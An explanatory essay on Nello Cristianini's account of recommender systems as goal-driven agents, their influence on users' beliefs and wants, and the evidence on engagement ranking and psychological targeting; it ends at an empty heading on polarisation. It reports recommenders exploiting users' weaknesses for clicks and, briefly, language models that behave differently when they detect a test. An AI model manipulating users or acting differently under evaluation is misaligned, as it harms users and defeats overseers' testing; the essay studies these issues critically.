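# Nello Cristianini on recommender systems, online platforms and AI's effects on society

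## Why does Cristianini call a recommender system an intelligent agent?

Recommender systems are programs that online shops, news sites, video services and social networks use to pick and rank items, such as products, news stories or videos, for a particular user. Since 2018 the computer scientist Nello Cristianini has argued, with the philosophers Christopher Burr and James Ladyman and the computer scientist Teresa Scantamburlo, that such a system is an agent because it pursues a goal, chooses its own actions and receives a reward that depends on what users do. He worries that an agent of this kind may steer people's behaviour, and in time change what they believe and want, without anyone at the company intending it. This worry assumes that the system is an agent, which depends as much on what the word "agent" should cover as on the software.

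Cristianini was born in Gorizia in 1968 and studied physics at Trieste, where he wrote his thesis on the theory of machine learning. He dates that project to 1995 in his interview with Anthony (2024), in *Meet the Academic*. After a doctorate at Bristol, he and John Shawe-Taylor wrote two well-known textbooks on support vector machines and related methods, which learn from examples where to draw the boundary between classes of data. He taught at the University of California, Davis, and then at Bristol, where he led ThinkBIG, the European Research Council project that produced his first papers on recommenders. By 2023 he had moved to the University of Bath and published *The Shortcut*, a book on AI for general readers. He then published *Machina Sapiens* (2024 in Italian, 2025 in English), *Sovrumano* (2025) and *Forma Mentis* (2026).

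### How a recommender works

Cristianini's usual example is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will choose based on what similar users have chosen. Suppose a site has four users and five videos. In this invented record, 1 means that the user clicked the video and 0 means that the user was shown it but did not click.

| User | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 | Video 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
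| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dina | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |

The site has room to offer Dina one more video. Videos 4 and 5 have two clicks each, so the program chooses between them by checking how far the other users agree with Dina on the three videos she has already been offered. Ana agrees on all three, Ben on two and Carla on none, which gives them weights of 1, 2/3 and 0. Ana and Ben clicked video 4, so its weighted score is (1 + 2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 1. Ben and Carla clicked video 5, which scores (2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.4, so the site offers Dina video 4.

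The program never needed to know what any of the videos was about. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, emphasise that it is enough for some users to prefer some items to others. Working systems use far more data. YouTube's records include how long a person watched, which videos the person ignored and how much time has passed since the last video. A site may also group its users by age, income, past purchases or personality traits inferred from their behaviour.

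### What makes it an agent

Burr and colleagues adapt their definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. An intelligent software agent is a program that has a model of its environment, uses the model to choose actions that further its goals, and gathers information with which it updates the model. What sets the recommender apart is that its environment includes a human being. The interaction runs in a cycle:

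1. The agent acts, for instance by offering a set of videos in a certain order.
2. The user responds. The response reveals something about the user, and it also fixes how much the agent's choice was worth.
3. The agent adjusts its model, and the cycle starts again.

In the idealised version, the agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is by that agent's own goals:

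EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

Here *s* is the current state of the environment, *a* is a possible action, and *s′* is a state that might follow. The agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility and adds up the results. If a click counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the sum is the probability of a click, and the agent maximises its click-through rate, the share of displayed items that users click. A different utility function can change the choice. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click that earns 2 cents, and another has a 4% chance of a click that earns 6 cents. The expected earnings are 0.20 and 0.24 cents, so an agent that maximises revenue offers the video that the user is less likely to click. Google's advertising network makes a similar calculation when it considers both advertisers' bids and the estimated chance of a click.

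Few real systems do the full calculation for every option. Most rely on rules of thumb tuned by trial and error, and the authors treat human users as limited in much the same way.

To call a system intelligent, Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, require only that its choices do better than random at achieving a goal. Ant colonies meet this definition, which requires neither consciousness nor any likeness to human thought. Near the end of *The Shortcut*, Cristianini suggests comparing these agents with garden snails rather than with people. In *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it*, written for a general audience, Cristianini (2023) gives a slightly more demanding definition of intelligence, "the ability to do the right thing in unfamiliar situations", and uses the example of a machine that recommends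 a new book to a user.

The 2021 definition is very broad. Keeping some quantity steady can count as pursuing a goal, so a thermostat seems to qualify. The 2018 definition is narrower because it requires learning, which a thermostat does not do. Under either definition, a critic who says recommenders are not *really* intelligent is objecting to the terminology and hardly to the argument, which depends on the fact that the program learns and on what it learns from.

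### The shortcuts

In Cristianini's account, early AI researchers hoped to find the principles behind language, vision or reasoning and program them into machines, but this failed for decades. In *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, Cristianini (2019) argues that the field began to progress again when researchers allowed themselves to skip three laborious steps.

The first shortcut AI researchers took was to do without explanation, since statistical patterns in data could produce useful behaviour whether or not anyone understood why they worked. Cristianini's favourite example is Frederick Jelinek of IBM, who built translation and speech systems from word statistics and joked that performance went up whenever he fired a linguist. This method needed enormous numbers of examples, so the second shortcut was to collect them "from the wild", meaning data that people had already produced for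 other purposes, above all on the web. Designers still had to find out what users wanted. Asking them was slow and many would not answer, so designers watched what users did and took that to be what they wanted.

This third shortcut, implicit feedback, bears most directly on recommenders and predates the platforms that now depend on it. According to Fontanin (2024), in *L'algoritmo, la scimmia e lo specchio*, Cristianini traces the expression at least to 1992 and to work by Dave Goldberg and colleagues on filtering email. In 1996 Justin Boyan, Dayne Freitag and Thorsten Joachims, who were designing a search engine, decided to record which results users followed rather than ask them which were good. They reasoned that a click was very probably a sign of relevance because users saw a detailed abstract of each result before clicking. Other researchers proposed implicit feedback for recommenders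 in 1998, and from the late 1990s Amazon showed customers what other buyers of the same item had also bought. Its automated recommendations cost less than those of its human reviewers and sold more, and the company, as Fontanin recounts from *The Shortcut*, soon dismissed the reviewers.

The 1996 reasoning was sound for search, because users had typed a query stating what they needed and read an abstract describing the result. On a video site's home page, they do neither. Yet the technique passed from search to recommendation almost unchanged, and Cristianini observes that the business model shifted at the same time from satisfying users to persuading them. Clicks were now treated as preferences that users had never expressed. A click might equally reveal a weakness, something the user cannot resist but would not endorse on reflection, and in Cristianini's view the agent "has no way of distinguishing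 between the two".

That is true of a program that learns only from clicks, but it is too strong a claim about one that also collects ratings or complaints. Cristianini himself suggests that recommenders could rely on what users deliberately tell them. He also acknowledges that the older method of asking people what they wanted worked poorly, because they are often unsure what they are looking for and dislike filling in forms about it. He calls the problems left by the shortcuts "ethical debt", by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up when they release something quickly and have to rebuild it later.

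### One agent made of software and people

In the 2018 paper, the agent is the program, and the user is part of its environment. Three years later, Cristianini and colleagues drew the boundary between agent and environment differently, using the idea of a social machine from Tim Berners-Lee and Mark Fischetti's 1999 book on the web. In a social machine, people do some of the component tasks and an infrastructure mediates between them. The infrastructure need not be digital, so assembly lines, auctions and bureaucracies all count.

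Some social machines only carry out orders. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, thousands of workers tag photographs or copy out handwritten receipts, and a customer outside the system specifies each task. The workers know what they are doing, though they may not know what the customer wants it for. Cristianini and his co-authors call such a machine heteronomous, meaning that someone outside it chooses its actions.

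The ESP game pairs strangers at random, shows both the same image, and asks each to guess the label the other will type. They cannot communicate, so their best strategy is to type the most probable word for the picture, and the words they agree on turn out to be good labels. Cristianini and his co-authors cite an estimate that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month. The players are trying to win a game and don't need to know that the system as a whole is producing an annotated dataset. YouTube works in a comparable way, but its viewers don't need a strategy. They repeatedly pick one video out of several, looking for entertainment or information, and their choices let the platform increase its viewing time and advertising revenue.

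Set out as an argument, the 2021 case runs roughly like this:

1. A system is an autonomous, goal-driven agent if its internal states and its past interactions determine its choices, and those choices do better than random at bringing about some outcome.
2. A video platform and its users, taken together, select videos in this way and do better than random at keeping people watching.
3. Neither the algorithm nor any single user settles the selection.
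4. Therefore the agent is the platform together with its users.

Premise 3 is the novel one. The table above supports it on a small scale, since Dina's recommendation came from Ana's and Ben's clicks, and her scores would have changed if Ben's history had been different. Cristianini had already given another reason in his 2019 chapter: companies often replace the algorithm without users noticing, and the users, videos and stored data change too, but the recommender continues to work much as before.

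Both observations show that the platform's behaviour depends on more than the algorithm, but it is less clear whether they make the users parts of the agent. A chess program that learned from grandmasters' games depends on the grandmasters, yet few people would call them components of it. The authors' best answer is that the platform's dependence on its users never stops, because it could not do its job without a constant supply of fresh choices. The 2018 and 2021 accounts are also easier to reconcile than they look. While Dina is deciding, she is in the agent's environment and everyone else's recorded clicks are in the agent, but a second later her click is in the agent too.

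### Whose goal is it?

If the whole system is an agent, we should be able to say what its goal is. Cristianini and his co-authors borrow the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's principle that "the purpose of a system is what it does", and define an agent's *telos*, or purpose, as the net effect of its choices. An eBay auction, for example, finds the person willing to pay most, although every bidder would prefer to hide their maximum and pay as little as possible.

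Beer's principle lets us identify a system's purpose without knowing what its designer intended. But a platform does many things, including selling advertising, occupying users' time and heating the buildings that house its servers, and the principle by itself counts them all as purposes. A stricter test, which goes a little beyond the paper, is to ask which outcome the system works to restore after a disturbance. When viewers tire of cookery videos, the recommender tries other videos until clicks recover, but it makes no comparable adjustment to keep the buildings warm. On this test, clicks or viewing time are the goal, and a shift in users' opinions is a by-product unless the system selects videos according to whether they produce it. Cristianini seems to want some such distinction, since he told Anthony that intended and secondary effects should be kept apart, which Beer's principle, read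 literally, does not allow.

One could still object that the company is the agent and the recommender its tool, since the company's engineers choose the objective and retune it when they dislike the results. Burr and colleagues grant that the designer selects the utility function, usually to serve the developer's own aims, such as raising revenue or spreading a political message. The 2021 paper replies that setting a goal is not the same as choosing each action. American eels all migrate to the Sargasso Sea, and the paper counts each eel as autonomous because it finds its own way there, even though it did not choose the destination. A recommender likewise makes its own choices in pursuing a goal set by others.

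This shows that a recommender does more than follow instructions, since no employee decides what Dina sees next. But the company may be an agent too. Cristianini and colleagues define agents in a way that includes organisations, so the natural conclusion is that there are two agents, and the company adjusts the recommender. The comparison with the eel is weak here, because nobody checks where the eels have ended up and resets their destination. Cristianini and colleagues have a stronger argument. Executives may want a social network free of outrageous content, but outside special cases such as auctions, there is no general method for turning a wish about the whole system into rules for its participants. The company therefore controls the goal but has much less control over the resulting behaviour, which makes it hard to decide who should answer for that behaviour. They also suggest that the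 system's goals may drift as new participants join. That is hard to reconcile with the fixed utility function described in 2018, and it seems more likely that the goal stays the same while the ways of reaching it change.

### Are chatbots the same kind of agent?

Cristianini has applied part of this account to language models. In AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023), he described spell checkers, recommenders and ChatGPT as successive cases in which designers gave up modelling the behaviour they wanted and instead exploited statistical patterns in human data. Sharing this method does not by itself make them the same kind of agent. *Machina Sapiens*, as Fontanin summarises it, specifies that ChatGPT is an agent that holds conversations, GPT-3 is the model it uses to make decisions, and the Transformer is the algorithm that builds the model. This matches the first part of the 2018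 definition, in which an agent acts using a model of its environment.

He also sees a difference between recommender systems and chatbots. In January 2024 he told Anthony that a machine built to increase clicks on short videos for teenagers might learn to exploit the vulnerabilities of particular viewers. The problem becomes "even more serious", he said, when machines such as GPT choose their own sub-goals, since any of these may violate human norms. That April, in *AI chatbots are bad at planning, but this could soon change* (2024), published in The Conversation, he explained that language models still built their answers one word at a time and could get stuck. With planning, they could weigh the long-term consequences of their actions and map out entire conversations, "or even negotiations".

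In *Forma Mentis*, reviewed in *Verso un'etologia dell'IA* (Donghi, 2026), Cristianini describes models that work through private text before they answer, and some that behave differently when they detect a test. He advises studying such systems as an ethologist studies animals, and getting used to minds that are neither parrots nor people. On whether they really believe or want anything, he follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom it is enough that attributing beliefs and desires to a system helps to explain and predict what it does. The 2021 paper applied much the same test to platforms, so by Cristianini's standards a chatbot can be an agent for the same reason that YouTube is one. But the recommender was a special case in 2018 because its reward was tied to what its user did next, and none of these statements makes that claim about chatbots.

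## How can such an agent change what people do and want?

In their 2018 paper, Burr and colleagues apply the expected-utility formula to the user as well as to the software. Someone looking at a page of videos can click one of them or leave. P is now how likely the user thinks each result is, and U is how good that result would be by the user's own goals. An outsider who wants to change the choice can therefore target the available actions, what the user expects, what the user stands to gain, or the shortcuts people use to avoid the calculation.

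### Four kinds of influence

Coercion limits the actions available to people by removing some or attaching conditions to them. The paper's example is a promotional video that users cannot skip on the way to the information they came for. This is a mild case, since they can still close the page. A German antitrust case against Facebook raised the harder question of whether a network so popular that leaving it means isolation coerces people into accepting its terms on personal data, or merely sets terms they are free to refuse.

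An agent can deceive users about what they will gain from an option without changing the options themselves. A clickbait headline, for example, leads users to expect something different from what is on the page. They reason correctly from that false premise and click, which is the result the agent was after.

The paper calls everything else persuasion and divides it into trading and nudging. In trading, the agent offers something that benefits both sides. For example, a hotel site may ask whether a guest cares more about price or location, then list the most suitable rooms first. The agent models what the guest values but does not adopt those values, because the guest's benefit is only a means to the booking. The agent can also change the payoff directly, for instance by offering a discount.

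Nudging works through the shortcuts people use to make decisions. Nobody can fully analyze every choice, so people take the first item, keep the site's default, or follow the crowd. A news feed might use social pressure to make a user more likely to share a story, without misdescribing the story, removing any options or changing any prices. The user may end up better or worse off.

An agent that learns only from clicks cannot tell a good trade from a successful nudge, so it will repeat whichever works.

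### When clicks and benefits come apart

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. An agent earns one point per click and must choose between two items. If the user ignores an item, both the user and the agent get zero points.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user clicks | 10% | 30% |
| Value of a click to the user | +5 | −1 |
| Agent's expected reward | 0.10 | 0.30 |
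| User's expected value | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The agent shows B. A perfectly rational user would never click it, since ignoring it is worth 0 and clicking is worth −1, so the example only works if the user is sometimes misled or sometimes gives in. But the agent's goal would differ from the user's even if the user were perfectly rational. If clicking B were worth +1, the agent would still show B, although A would serve the user better (0.5 against 0.3), because the agent counts all clicks equally, however much they benefit the user.

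Large platforms rank by more than clicks. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Etienne Brown (2025) reproduces a simplified ranking formula in which a probable comment counts three times as much as a probable like, and a probable share ten times as much. The formula also subtracts points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. These deductions might penalize B if its headline were false, but they would not penalize an accurately labelled video that the user cannot resist and later regrets, because the formula does not measure regret.

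Now suppose clicking B makes the user more likely to click it again. The agent offers B ten times per round, and each click raises the next round's click rate by one percentage point.

1. In the first round the agent expects three clicks. They cost the user 3 points of value and raise the click rate from 30% to 33%.
2. In the second round it expects 3.3 clicks. They cost the user 3.3 points and raise the rate to 36.3%.

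Ten offers of A would have been worth +5 to the user each time. B's click rate rose by 3 points and then by 3.3, and this growing increase makes the process a positive feedback loop. The loop also entrenches B, since A would now need a click rate above 36.3% to displace it.

All of this assumes that exposure makes B more attractive. If users instead tire of B, and each click takes a point off the rate, B falls below 10% in the eleventh round and the agent switches to A. The model allows both possibilities, and only evidence about real users can show which is correct.

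### Changed beliefs and changed wants

The first version of the example, with fixed click rates, shows what Burr and colleagues call a first-order effect, in which the agent may learn but the user doesn't change. In a second-order effect, the user changes too, because people also learn from the interaction. Long exposure can alter the user's beliefs about the world (P) or what the user wants (U).

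Burr and colleagues give a political example of changed beliefs. A user reads articles that fit their views, and the recommender supplies more of the same. The user adapts to these and clicks on more extreme articles, which leads the agent to offer more of those. The loop relies on the user mistaking the selection for a fair sample of what people think, when the agent chose the articles by how likely the user was to click them. This mistake is easy to make. Burr and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and others suggesting that people assume what they hear is true and relevant unless something prompts them to doubt it.

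The step from a narrower diet of articles to a more extreme one needs more support than the rest of this loop. Showing people more of the same narrows their diet but doesn't by itself make it more extreme. For opinions to become more extreme, slightly stronger articles must also attract more clicks than familiar ones, and the paper says only that the new diet is "perhaps" more extreme.

The loop that changes what users want starts when a user enjoys a certain kind of video, comes back and clicks on similar ones. The recommender learns from those clicks how to reward that user. The reward is also unpredictable, like a slot machine's payouts, since refreshing a feed only sometimes brings up something new. Burr and colleagues borrow the term "failure mode" for a weak point in human decision-making from A. David Redish, who observed that heroin produces euphoria by acting on receptors that evolved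 to help us recognise things of value. They suspect that a recommender could find similar weak points by trial and error, and that the result might be compulsive use, unlike a search for a holiday, which normally ends once the user has booked one. They thought the evidence in 2018 was insufficient to settle the matter.

Either loop can arise without anyone planning it. In the worked example, the designers told the agent only to collect clicks. It earned nothing for changing users' tastes, which changed as a side effect of the clicking. Burr and colleagues do not suggest that intention is always absent, however. They quote a former president of Facebook, who said that its designers had set out to consume as much of users' time and attention as possible by "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". A lack of intention does not excuse anyone either. In *The autonomous choice architect*,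 Mills (2022) argues that human beings remain responsible for such systems, above all the people who programme them.

The harm is also harder to measure when the user's wants change. Suppose that after a few months the user comes to love B and values a click at +1. With the click rate at 36.3%, each showing is worth −0.363 by the user's old goals and +0.363 by the new ones. The model defines utility by the user's own goals, so it doesn't determine which set should count. Burr and colleagues raise a related difficulty when they observe that a user may not have a "real goal or intention" for an agent to serve. Calling the change a loss requires a way to tell which wants are really the user's own, which theories of autonomy try to provide.

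### Two views of autonomy

Philosophers broadly agree that autonomy is the ability to govern one's own behaviour, but they disagree about what that requires. Harry Frankfurt argues that a person's desires have to fit together. In his view, someone who wants to watch another video but also wants to be rid of that desire is not in control if they watch it, even if they click freely. Catriona Mackenzie and others focus on whether a person's material and social surroundings offer real opportunities to act. Burr and colleagues present both views without choosing between them.

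Each view covers cases that the other may not. One user keeps watching B and wishes they could stop, on a site where A is one click away. This is a failure on Frankfurt's account, but may not be one on an account based on opportunities. A second user is content with B and has never heard of A, because the agent never shows it. This user has no conflict of desires but lacks an opportunity. An agent that maximises clicks could produce both cases with the same policy.

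Brown develops Frankfurt's side of the argument. Someone who pauses for twelve seconds on an eye-catching video may enjoy such videos, may consider them a waste of time, or may have stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking. The program receives the same signal in all three cases. Brown concludes that such systems work by design against the desires users endorse.

That conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. A program that cannot detect what people endorse will still sometimes offer it by luck, and often because many people endorse what they click on. Brown also sees a benefit. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept offering her series and music on lesbian themes. The recommendations prompted her to consider a question, which she then answered for herself. But recommendations can mislead in the same way. Brown imagines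 Farah, a progressive Muslim who is offered conservative content because of her London neighbourhood. Farah infers that she must behave like a conservative, and limits contact with her relatives.

Joris Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that harmony among desires is too weak a test. If manipulation or upbringing has shaped all of a person's desires, those desires may be in harmony and still not be the person's own. The stock example is a wife who willingly puts her husband's wishes before hers because she was brought up to do so. The objection is especially serious for second-order effects, because a process that changes what people want could also change what they want to want. Graff therefore asks that people be able to respond to good reasons and that their choices cohere with their longer-term commitments.

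In Graff's example, Alice scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, and buys concert tickets through an advertisement that appears next. The program has learned that people like Alice click on advertisements like this one after seeing photographs like these. If her friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert at that moment, her state of mind would have been the same, but we would not accuse him of manipulating her.

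The usual accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to have a certain intention or attitude. Graff argues that one cannot reliably find this in a company, a single employee or an algorithm, and so treats the wrong as a kind of negligence. Other things being equal, a platform does wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and could avoid doing so, just as a housing company does wrong when its neglected building collapses, whatever it intended. This fits Cristianini's argument that harm can arise without anyone aiming at it. Graff's account requires the risk to be real and greater than the ordinary risks of being influenced by other people. Graff offers reasons to think it is, but describes the examples as illustrations and leaves a fuller review of the evidence to others.

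### Sunstein's reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* (2008) with the economist Richard Thaler, has answered many critics of nudging. He first argues that some "choice architecture", or arrangement of options, is unavoidable, because a shop has to put its products somewhere and a website must have a design. In Verfassungsblog's *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), he calls it "pointless" to object to nudging as such, although one can object to particular nudges, such as a rule that counts voters as supporters of the incumbent unless they indicate otherwise.

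His second argument is that many nudges support autonomy. Reminders and warnings help people make informed choices. Sunstein (2016) points out in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that a satnav helps drivers reach a destination they chose, and that they can ignore it without penalty.

Part of this disagreement is over the word. Sunstein counts a satnav as a nudge because it steers people and leaves them free, and he denies that a nudge must exploit a bias. Burr and colleagues reserve the term for influence that targets biases and shortcuts, so by their definitions a satnav looks more like a trade. Its innocence therefore tells us little about the practices that worry them. They do accept, however, that some nudges in their own sense can help. A prompt that makes a user stop before sharing an emotional news story may lead to a more deliberate choice. They distinguish four possible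 outcomes:

| | The user gains utility | The user loses utility |
|---|---|---|
| **More autonomy** | The user makes a free, informed choice and benefits from it | The user passes over good recommendations to browse the full catalogue |
| **Less autonomy** | A default setting makes a good choice on the user's behalf | A coercive or deceptive nudge delivers nothing of value |

The last example doesn't quite fit their own definitions, under which a nudge neither coerces nor deceives. Item B, accurately labelled and hard to resist, would fit that cell better.

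Burr and colleagues also grant that an agent which controls how options appear cannot avoid nudging people in some way. Any order a feed uses will influence people, but it need not be the order that gets the most clicks from each of them. A chronological list, for example, is also a choice architecture, but it does not adapt to anyone's weaknesses.

Sunstein could agree with all of this. He says nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", and he concedes that autonomy is at risk when the designer of a choice disregards people's ends or seriously limits their ability to opt out. An agent that shows B because B earns more clicks has disregarded the user's ends, so Sunstein's reply, which defends nudging in general, does not justify what that agent does.

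### Nudges that learn

A recommender can learn which message works on a particular person, and when, whereas a government that enrols everyone in a pension scheme nudges all its citizens in the same way. Advertisers already infer personality traits from online behaviour and adapt their wording to them. In *The Shortcut*, Cristianini stresses how unequal the agent and the user are, since the agent can learn from billions of users and has access to personal information about each.

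This weakens Sunstein's reply in two ways. People are still formally free to refuse a nudge, but that freedom protects them less when the agent has picked a moment at which that particular person seldom refuses. Sunstein also wants nudges to be transparent and subject to public scrutiny, which is feasible for a single default rule printed on a form but much harder when every user sees something different and the next click may change it again.

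But personalisation can also help people do what they have already decided to do. Burr and colleagues give the example of someone who has committed to sleeping better and whose fitness tracker reminds them to get ready for bed at a time suited to them. Sunstein has since gone further in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), proposing personalised "choice engines" to help consumers who lack information or suffer from biases, and warning that self-interested actors might use the same tools to exploit them. In *Algorithmic Harm* (2026), Sunstein and Bar-Gill attribute both the benefits and the harms of consumer algorithms largely to personalisation, and consider unsophisticated consumers the most vulnerable.

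Adaptive nudges, then, seem to make an agent better at pursuing whatever goal it has. If it is rewarded for clicks, learning makes Sunstein's safeguards less effective just where users need them most. If it pursues the user's own ends, much of the objection disappears, though perhaps not all. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026), suggests that the greatest danger of a choice engine "is that it works". Someone who finds its advice right every time has little reason to keep deciding for themselves, and may end up in the table's cell for higher utility and lower autonomy.

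How serious that would be depends on how independent people were to begin with. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) build on the 2018 paper in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. They warn against judging recommenders by the ideal of a person free from outside influence, since decades of psychology suggest that circumstances shape everyone's choices. They consider a recommendation a threat when it overrides people's needs instead of serving them, especially through manipulation or deceit.

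They also distinguish the ability to act autonomously from the right to be treated as someone who has that ability. An experienced user who recognises clickbait keeps the ability, but a site designed to trick that user still violates the right. A platform can therefore wrong people without changing their behaviour. Cristianini's larger worry, that recommenders alter what people believe and want, applies only if those changes occur.

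## Does the evidence show that recommenders steer people against their interests?

There is good evidence that how a feed ranks posts affects what people click on and how they feel as they read. Evidence that it lastingly changes what they believe or want is much weaker, and most of it dates from after 2018, when Burr and colleagues set out their argument.

### Do clicks show what people want?

Cristianini had studied clicks for years before he wrote about software agents. In *What Makes Us Click?* (2012), Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini modelled the readers of six news outlets, including the BBC, CBS and *The New York Times*. They paired top stories from the same outlet and day, only one of which had reached the outlet's most-clicked list. Their program used only each story's headline and short description, much as a reader would, and learned a weight for every word so that the popular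 story tended to get the higher total. When the six models were tested on stories from later weeks, they picked the popular one more often than chance, and only two ever fell below 60%, where guessing would score 50%.

The team then scored the top stories of 33 British and American outlets. The model of BBC readers rated stories from the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* as the most appealing, and the BBC came 25th. In 2018 Burr and colleagues asked why these readers didn't simply read the tabloids, and suggested that people may not look for such stories but cannot resist them when they see them.

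The experiment gives this reading only weak support. Burr and colleagues write as if the model had predicted clicks across all 33 outlets, but Hensinger and colleagues tested its predictions on the original six and only scored the rest. Nobody observed BBC readers choosing between a BBC story and one from the *Mirror*. *The Guardian* and *New Scientist* also scored above the BBC, and neither is an obvious guilty pleasure. BBC readers did not avoid serious news either, since their model rated politics above entertainment. This was unusual. Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini found in *The Appeal of Politics on Online Readers* that public affairs content made articles less appealing to 12 of 14 audiences. Someone can want a reliable newspaper and still open its liveliest story first, and the 2012 paper itself warns that people's reasons for clicking on an article may differ from their reasons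 for choosing an outlet.

Burr and colleagues also cited figures showing that people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook and that 64% of them regretted it. The figures came from Moment, an iPhone app that tracks screen time and helps people reduce it. According to the Internet Health Report, Moment asked users a yes-or-no question about whether they were happy with the time they spent on each app, which is not quite the same as asking about regret. Baer, in *The apps that make us happiest*, puts the number who answered at about 20,000, or 4% of Moment's users, while Quartz's *23 minutes is the right amount of time to spend on facebook* gives roughly 13,600 for one three-month period. These people had installed an app to cut down their screen time and then volunteered an opinion, so they were probably less happy with their phones than most. The 59 minutes was also the average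 only for those who answered "no", while those who answered "yes" averaged 22 minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran a much better test on Twitter, now X, for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers gathered the ten latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

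A 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured anger most. The tweets it chose scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for anger than chronological ones, roughly a medium effect in social science, and 0.24 higher for hostility towards the other political side. Readers also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets (0.17 standard deviations). They did not prefer the ranking's political tweets to the chronological ones, though they tended to prefer its choices among tweets in general.

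This study is stronger than a similar audit from the same period because Milli and colleagues asked participants what they wanted. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets, but users might have welcomed them. Survey answers can be unreliable too, since people may claim more respectable tastes than they have. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but participants may also have seen more posts they agreed with.

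Some kinds of engagement are better guides to people's values than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the values of 715 American users of X with those expressed in their feeds. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), but at −0.15 with those in posts the ranking promoted. In a replication, the correlation with promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

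Likes and reposts matched users' own values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them, but they have not tested this. Their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

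Cristianini's claim that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want therefore holds up for political posts on X, but less well for everything else. For political posts, the fault lies partly with the designers' choice of which behaviour to reward.

### Does knowing someone's personality make persuasion stronger?

In *Can Machines Read our Minds?*, Burr and Cristianini (2019) reviewed 26 studies in which programs used people's behaviour or physical signals to infer psychological characteristics such as mood, intelligence and depression. In most of the studies, researchers gave a group of people a psychological test, recorded their behaviour, and trained a program to predict the test scores from that behaviour. The program could then estimate the score of someone who had never taken the test and might not have agreed to take it.

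In the best-known of these studies, Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook likes of 58,466 volunteers to predict their personality traits and intelligence. The predictions correlated with test results at 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.39 for intelligence. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation between people, which is enough to sort a million users into rough groups, but many predictions about individual users will be wrong.

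Programs also tended to be less accurate outside the conditions in which they were trained. One recognised emotions in 96% of the photographs from its own collection but 65% of those from other collections. Another, trained on Twitter users who posted little about politics, identified the political side of 68% of these users but only 54% of politicians. Burr and Cristianini did not attempt a systematic review, and they accept that many of the methods were not yet accurate enough for practical use.

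They relied on Sandra Matz and colleagues' *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) for the further claim that inferred traits make persuasion stronger. The paper reports three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached 3.5 million people. Matz and colleagues used likes to find audiences who were probably extraverted or introverted, or high or low in openness, and showed them advertisements written either for their own type or for the opposite one. Matching advertisements drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases, but these are relative increases on very small numbers. In the beauty retailer's campaign that produced the purchase figure, about 3.1 million people saw the advertisements and 390 bought something.

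Burr and colleagues called this "clear evidence" that software agents could significantly control behaviour. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson (2018) disagreed in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Facebook's delivery system learns who responds to each advertisement and looks for more people like them, so it does not show competing advertisements at random. The extraverts who saw the "extravert" advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the other, in age or shopping habits for instance, and those differences could have produced some of the extra sales. Matz and colleagues replied that such differences were highly unlikely to explain their results.

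The objection is awkward for the 2018 paper because the experiment's confound is itself a learning agent that chooses what people see. If Eckles and colleagues are right, the campaigns may still show such an agent finding receptive customers, but not that it needs to know anyone's personality to do so.

In a later study, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) randomly assigned political messages written by GPT-4 to 8,587 people. Messages tailored to a reader's demographic and political details shifted opinion by 4.8 percentage points on average, and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance. The details came from the readers themselves, not from their online behaviour, so the study does not directly repeat Matz's campaigns. But it makes a large general advantage for tailoring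 look doubtful, at least in politics. Even where tailoring increases sales, that does not show that buyers lost out, because a well-matched advertisement may benefit the buyer too.

### Do feeds polarise?

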